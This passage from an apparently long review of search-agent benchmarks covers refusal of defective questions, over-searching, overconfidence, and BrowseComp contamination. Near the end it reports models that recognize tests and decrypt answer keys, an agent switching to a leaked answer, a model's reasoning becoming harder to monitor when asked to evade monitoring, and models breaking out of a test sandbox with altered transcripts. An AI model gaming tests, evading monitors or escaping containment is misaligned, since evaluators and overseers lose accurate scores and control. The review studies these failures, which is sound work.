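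Of the defective questions, 486 have a false premise, like the one about Bo Jackson, 317 have no known answer, and the other 86 leave out necessary context. One of these 86 asks which criteria "we" had to meet to adopt the euro, without identifying the country. In a manual check of 89 questions, 80 met the main quality criteria, so about one in ten may be flawed.

The main score is the correct-halting rate, the share of questions on which the agent declines to answer, asks for clarification or challenges the question for the right reason. The agent gets no credit for saying only "I couldn't find enough information" or for giving up on one of the sound hops. Without this rule, an agent that refused every question would score 100%.

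The scores are low mainly because models seldom refuse. Requiring the right reason for a refusal has little effect on the results, because when models refused, they gave the right reason 84.7% to 98.4% of the time. GLM-5.1 did so in 123 of its 125 refusals.

HopRefusalBench contains no sound questions, so an agent that found fault with every premise would not lose any points. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a test of general tool use, such as booking travel. Each of its 263 tasks has one version that the agent should carry out and another, almost identical, that it should decline. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

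### Results by model, position and type

Xie, Sun and colleagues tested ten models with thinking turned off. The models could make up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and nobody told them that they could refuse. GLM-5.1 judged the responses, and a human reviewer agreed with 87.2% of its labels in a sample. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Correct halting, no search | Correct halting, with search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
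|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

The best rate was 42.9%, and search lowered the rate for nine of the ten models. Without search, Kimi K2.5 correctly objected that Bo Jackson no longer plays. After seven searches, it took his role as a Chicago White Sox ambassador to mean that he still played for them, and named the most valuable team in their league.

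Part of the drop may come from the small search budget. Kimi K2.6 ran out of searches on 15.5% of two-step questions and 63.3% of five-step ones, and it might have properly refused some of them with more searches. But *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with up to ten searches. It tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%.

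All ten models on HopRefusalBench did best when the defect was in the last hop. Qwen3.5-397B halted correctly on 55.4% of those questions, compared with 31.2% for middle defects and 29.6% for root defects. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 38.5%, 7.8% and 16.7%. Xie, Sun and colleagues think that a plausible continuation distracts the model from the defective hop.

Questions with defects at different positions also differ in defect type and number of steps. Root questions include fewer false premises, the easiest type, but for Qwen3.5-397B this would explain only about five points of the 26-point gap between root and last. Questions with a middle defect need at least three steps by design, and across the benchmark every model did worse on chains of three or more steps than on two-step chains.

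Correct-halting rates also varied consistently with the type of defect. They ranged from 17.1% to 59.0% for false premises, 11.0% to 27.4% for unknown answers, and 1.2% to 11.6% for missing context. A search can turn up a page that contradicts a false premise, but when context is missing, the agent can fill the gap with a guess.

The grading of missing context may be too strict. Without search, Qwen3.5-397B took "we" in the euro question to mean the UK, corrected the idea that the UK had adopted the euro, and explained the criteria. Many people would find that answer helpful, but it counts as a failure.

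Agents often continued even after finding evidence that a question was defective. One question asks for the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. GPT-5.4's first search returned enough evidence to identify the scientist as Isaac Newton, who had no pop hits. The model then produced another 15,248 tokens and answered with the release date of "Magic", by Olivia Newton-John.

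### Does a failed search show that there is no answer?

An agent that finds nothing may simply have searched badly, so it could be wrong to refuse. A small calculation shows how much a failure should count. Suppose 90% of questions have an answer, and each search finds an existing answer 30% of the time, independently of the others. After n failed searches, the probability that the question has an answer is

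0.9 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.1).

The probability that the question has an answer is 86% after one failed search, 60% after five and 20% after ten. In practice, similar queries to the same search engine tend to fail together, so repeated failures lower the probability less than this. If every question has an answer, as in most benchmarks, the probability stays at 100% however many searches fail.

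HopRefusalBench mostly avoids the objection. Its judge doesn't count sparse results or repeated failures when deciding at what point an agent had enough evidence to refuse. The evidence must contradict the premise, show what is missing or establish that nobody knows the answer. This standard is hardest to meet for unknown answers, because few web pages state that a fact is unknown.

The objection is stronger when the answer exists but the search tool can't find it. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) created this situation by removing the passages relevant to 557 questions from a search index. The tool still returned its closest matches, so a failed search looked like a successful one. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never abstained. It answered about 41% of the questions correctly from memory and about 51% incorrectly.

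Opus 5.5 would therefore have lost many correct answers if it had refused to answer after a failed search. But with a one-point penalty for each error, its answers would have scored slightly below zero overall. The true score may be higher, because the automatic grader marked some good answers wrong.

Some models abstain more often when told that a search has failed. When the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results, the average abstention rate of two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. The rate for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. However, the experimenters knew which passages were missing, whereas a real search tool would have to detect its own failures. The detectors that Chandradevan and colleagues tried either missed many failures or rejected many good results.

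### Searching without settling

Agents often recognize that a search has failed but keep searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents *HotpotQA* questions and a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents called these irrelevant results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions.

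Claude Haiku 4.5 would have done better if it had stopped searching sooner. When the harness forced it to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. When it could choose when to stop, it answered only one of the 284. Smaller models did answer when told how many actions they had left, but mostly on the last action allowed. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, these models searched a failing source about twice as much and did no better.

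An agent can also keep searching after it has enough to answer. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) examined 523 searches by Search-R1 on 200 questions. The agent could already have answered correctly before 143 of them (27.3%). For ten questions, further searching turned a right answer into a wrong one. Stopping at the best moment each time would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%, so most of the unnecessary searches did not change the result.

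Stronger agents were more likely to run out of time or tool calls on *MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, April 2026), a benchmark of 162 questions that require images, video or other non-text evidence and tend to bring up conflicting pages. Gemini Pro models using their built-in search exceeded the tool-call limit and returned nothing on an average of 12.7% of questions, compared with 3.1% and 0.4% for the cheaper Flash and Lite models. Gemini Deep Research, a dedicated research agent, timed out on 33.1%.

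Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 44 searches per question and the Pro models about 35, even though they describe the cheaper models as searching less and settling on an answer sooner. The tools probably affected the number of searches too. The built-in search couldn't process video, so an agent might keep looking for evidence it had no way to open. In a harness that could handle video, the Pro models averaged fewer than nine searches, and their accuracy rose from about 29% to 40%. People averaged 2.9 searches and scored 71.4% on a sample of 50 questions.

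An agent can also stop too soon partway through a chain, by accepting a wrong intermediate answer and moving on. Wang and colleagues examined where errors occur using 50 two-step questions with known intermediate answers. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers, 57.7% went wrong at the first step and 42.3% at the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that early errors cause more failures and often carry through to the final answer.

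A run can reach the second step only if it gets past the first. The percentages match 15 and 11 failures, which would mean that 15 of 50 runs (30%) failed at the first step and 11 of the remaining 35 (31%) failed at the second. The two steps therefore seem about equally hard.

### Lists with no clear end

An agent can stop searching on a single-answer question once a candidate fits every clue, but when a question has many valid answers, finding one that fits doesn't show that the list is complete. Gupta and colleagues found that agents sometimes stopped too early on these questions and sometimes padded their lists with doubtful items.

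People have the same difficulty. Wu, Wen and colleagues (*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, Findings of ACL 2026) asked whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which show had the most episodes. One annotator concluded that KAF had never hosted one. Another found a short series, and a more systematic search later found several much longer ones. An answer key based on the first annotator's work would have penalized any agent that found one of these shows.

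The VERITAS benchmark avoids this problem by using hashes. A hash function turns a text into a random-looking code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. One task might ask for the Taylor Swift song from 2012 whose title has a given hash. The hash is useless as a search query, so the agent has to list the songs and check each title's hash.

If an agent checks T of N candidates at random, its chance of finding all k targets is roughly (T/N)ᵏ. An agent that checks 80% of the candidates has an 80% chance of finding a single target, but only about a 41% chance of finding all four when there are four. GPT-5 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 47.5% of the medium tasks and 20.0% of the hardest. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 30.0% to 6.7%.

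VERITAS measures coverage better than it measures the decision to stop. The agent knows it has finished when it finds a matching hash, and until then every unchecked candidate is equally likely to be the target. On an ordinary list task, by contrast, later searches tend to find fewer new items, and the agent has to judge when another search is no longer worthwhile.

### Overconfidence

An agent needs to know roughly how likely it is to be right to decide sensibly whether to answer. On LoHoSearch, Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro (13.3%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (15.6%) had similar accuracy, but Gemini's calibration error was roughly 72 points and Claude's was roughly 31. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model, had an error of about 48 points. Gemini's error must come mostly from overconfidence, because a model that is right so rarely has little room to be underconfident.

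A scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers can fail to stop an overconfident model from guessing. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested older models on BrowseComp. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave its confidence as 90% to 94%, it was right 53.3% of the time. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three points and declining scores zero, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A model that answered based on its stated confidence of at least 90% would have an expected score of 0.533 − 0.467 × 3 ≈ −0.87 per question.

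Stated confidence is still useful for comparing answers in the BrowseComp tests, as it is on LoHoSearch. Accuracy was close to zero for answers with less than 70% confidence, and more than twice the overall average for those above 95%. A developer could therefore set a confidence threshold from measured accuracy instead of assuming the stated percentages are correct.

*DualStake* (2026) points out that most work on research agents measures confidence only after the final answer. That is too late to help an agent decide whether to search again, so *DualStake* tracks confidence at each step.

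## Leaked answers and saturated benchmarks

BrowseComp has little room left to separate the best agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch page from around September 2026, lists three models with scores above 90%. The benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can find well-hidden facts by searching, but a model may also answer correctly because it learned the answer in training, came across a copy of the benchmark online during the test, or recognized the test and looked for its answers. Researchers call this contamination.

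### Answers learned in training

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes four things a model may have learned in training: the question itself, its source documents, the later outcome of an event it asks about, and the general pattern of such questions. Keeping a benchmark private prevents only the first. This is a serious limit for multi-hop benchmarks, because their questions are mostly based on public pages that developers also use as training text.

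Closed-book runs can detect answers that a model recalls without searching, but not where those answers came from. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without searching. It may have been trained on leaked answers, or just on a lot of information about the people and events involved. These runs also miss partial recall, which can let a model skip a hop even when it can't recall the final answer.

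A canary string is a distinctive run of characters that authors put in a benchmark's files so that developers can find and remove those files from training data. BrowseComp has one, and its dataset is also encrypted. The string works only if every copy includes it, and people sometimes remove it when they repost a benchmark. Filters that look for overlapping text miss reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level.

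### Answers found during the test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents find a benchmark's answers while taking it. They ran three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then checked whether the URLs of the agents' sources pointed to copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site. The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one run, an agent switched to the published answer after comparing it with its own.

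High accuracy on these questions could mean that the copies helped or that the questions were easy, so the team reran the questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5).

Blocking one site doesn't remove answers leaked on other sites. When Han and colleagues restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Later pages had evidently helped, though some may have contained ordinary evidence rather than leaked answers. Date filters are also unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) judged them inadequate for testing how well models forecast past events.

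In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions and sorted the search results by whether they only pointed to a benchmark, contained the question or its source, or also gave the answer. Only the pages with answers consistently helped. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions from India, the agent found such pages for nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those right. Excluding those questions would lower its score from 87.3% to about 85%.

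The paper also reports that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to be based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on those where no benchmark-related web address appeared in its results. But the two scores cover different sets of questions, and the team detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149. Those three could raise the overall score by at most two points.

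An agent can also find many leaked answers without scoring much higher. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another of the medical sets, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to check the retrieved pages for leaked answers. On one dataset, the model caught 83.3% of the cases that people had identified, with no false alarms. The method requires a full record of what the agent read, but commercial research agents often provide only a summary and a list of URLs.

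### When a model recognizes the test

Blocking known copies of a benchmark is less effective against a model that detects it is being tested and identifies the benchmark, because it can then search for the answer file instead of the evidence. Encryption hides BrowseComp's answers from an ordinary search, but it may not stop an agent that can write and run code to decrypt them.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after improving its checks for "unintended solutions". The correction notice in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) links to an article on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. The notice doesn't separate ordinary leaks from cases where the model recognized the test and decrypted the answers. Anthropic made a similar correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

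| Model and setup | Answers flagged by the improved check | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |

For the multi-agent runs, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the flagged questions. Opus still got eight of its 11 right, and Sonnet got five. For the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong, which probably overcorrects, because the models might have found some of those answers without the leaks.

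The corrections are small, but they show that the original checks missed cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had blocked known sites, had a model read every transcript, and had people review the suspicious ones, but the improved check found three more cases.

Transcript review also depends on what the model writes down, so a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it may be hard to catch. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's when testers asked it to evade monitoring. Angulo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which models taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 broke out of their isolated test environment, and investigators found that some transcripts had been altered. The developer had deliberately relaxed the safety settings for that test, and accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

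### How BrowseComp scores rose

Zhao and colleagues describe BrowseComp scores as rising from 30% in August 2025 to over 90% by May 2026, which exaggerates the gain for the best systems. The 30% may refer to DeepSeek-V3.1, which has that score in Wizwand's *Agentic Search on BrowseComp*. In Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 54.9%, and ChatGPT agent, released that July, has 68.9%. Measured from ChatGPT agent's score, the best systems gained a little over 20 points.

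The scores below come from Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard, R&D World (2026), and OpenAI's launch page. Developers generally chose their own tools and budgets.

| Model | Main score | With several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | – |
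| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | – |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is older than the models at the bottom of the table, so its score is weak evidence of how Google's newest models compare. On 1,266 questions, a score of 91% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the last three models are practically tied. Some of the remaining errors may also be due to faulty questions, since the students who checked BrowseComp-Plus found some in the original benchmark.

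### What explains the rise

Better models account for part of the rise in scores. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 when both used the same average number of tokens. In *BrowseComp*, a comparison of search setups, OpenRouter gave four models the same search engine and up to 25 search turns. Their scores ranged from 74.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 89.0% for Claude Opus 5.

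A model can score higher because it searches better or because it knows more. The fresh questions in *LiveBrowseComp* help to separate the two. In its results table, 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp (the range in the abstract is 25 to 40), although people solved about 30% of the questions on both. The order of the models also changed. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 by almost 17 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by nearly four on the fresh questions.

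A lower score on newer questions doesn't prove contamination by itself. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues found that such drops depend heavily on how the questions are written, even when the source material is the same. The similar human scores partly weaken this objection, but the new questions could still be harder for models in particular.

Scores depend heavily on the search budget. In OpenRouter's test, Claude Opus 5 scored 35.8% with one search turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25, while the cost per question rose from 14 cents to 99 cents. The agent saw only excerpts from search results and couldn't open pages. The test doesn't measure how much of the rise in scores since 2025 came from developers spending more.

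The effect of a budget also depends on the model. Anthropic found that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved Opus 4.6's score, but the older Sonnet 4.5 didn't benefit from a larger limit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.3% with one turn, ahead of Opus 5, and 82.4% with 25 turns, behind Opus 5. BrowseComp is designed to require many searches, so a score of 46.3% after a single turn suggests that the model had already memorized a good deal, although OpenRouter argues that memorization is of little use on this test.

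There is good evidence that better tools also raise scores. Changing only the search engine moved Opus 5's score between 82.2% and 89.0%. Managing the context window and checking answers before submitting them added 14 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Using several agents added 4.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 5.3 for Mythos 5, but this usually means more searching, so part of the gain may come from the extra searching.

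Training on similar synthetic questions is a plausible cause, because developers now generate BrowseComp-style puzzles in large numbers. But no published experiment seems to have isolated its effect on BrowseComp scores. Angulo and colleagues suggest a test that could help. Researchers would decide in advance on changes to a question, such as different names or numbers, that don't alter what is required to solve it, then compare scores on the original and changed versions. Even a clear effect would be hard to interpret, because practice on such puzzles may teach a model both to recognize the format and to search well.

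Leaks during the test explain very little of the rise, at least for the two Claude models that Anthropic rechecked. Its corrections lowered their scores by a quarter to three-quarters of a point. Leaks could have affected other developers' scores more, but they would have to be far more common to explain a 20-point gain. Knowledge from training is more likely to have inflated scores substantially.

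### Replacing a worn-out benchmark

Keeping questions private is the simplest protection against leaks, but outsiders then can't check them for errors and have to trust whoever runs the test. The questions may still get out, because an agent's searches contain parts of them, and Han and colleagues warn that publishing search logs can spread the benchmark. The pages that hold the evidence remain public, so a model can still learn the answers in training.

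New questions do more to stop models from answering from memory, but they take a lot of work to produce. For *LiveBrowseComp*, three people tried each question, and the team dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. The 335 questions that remained therefore took at least 500 hours of failed or slow attempts, not counting the time spent writing them, checking the evidence, and testing rejected questions. The team would have to repeat much of this work for each new edition, and scores from different editions are comparable only if the difficulty stays the same. NEEDLE's program produces new questions with less work, but only for testing search engines.

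A frozen document collection, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, keeps an agent away from copies of the answers on the live web. Building one takes a great deal of checking, and a model can still recall answers it memorized in training. A frozen collection also helps only if it contains no leaked answers. A research agent from the company Valyu seems to search a restricted set of sources. In the medical tests, it found no leaked answers for MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed.

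Harder generated questions, like those in LoHoSearch, again leave room for higher scores, but it is also harder to confirm that each has only one answer. Making questions harder doesn't prevent leaks. Zhao and colleagues published LoHoSearch on Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues found copies of other benchmarks.

Even with these remedies, a benchmark's authors can't guarantee that a later run is free of leaks, because that depends on which agent someone tests and what it can access. Angulo and colleagues therefore want developers to report contamination checks and budgets with every score. Two reviewers checked 41 documents for them, including developers' reports and evaluation papers. Only 13% reported the budget, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination (four from training and one during the test). These figures are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed about how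 to classify the documents.
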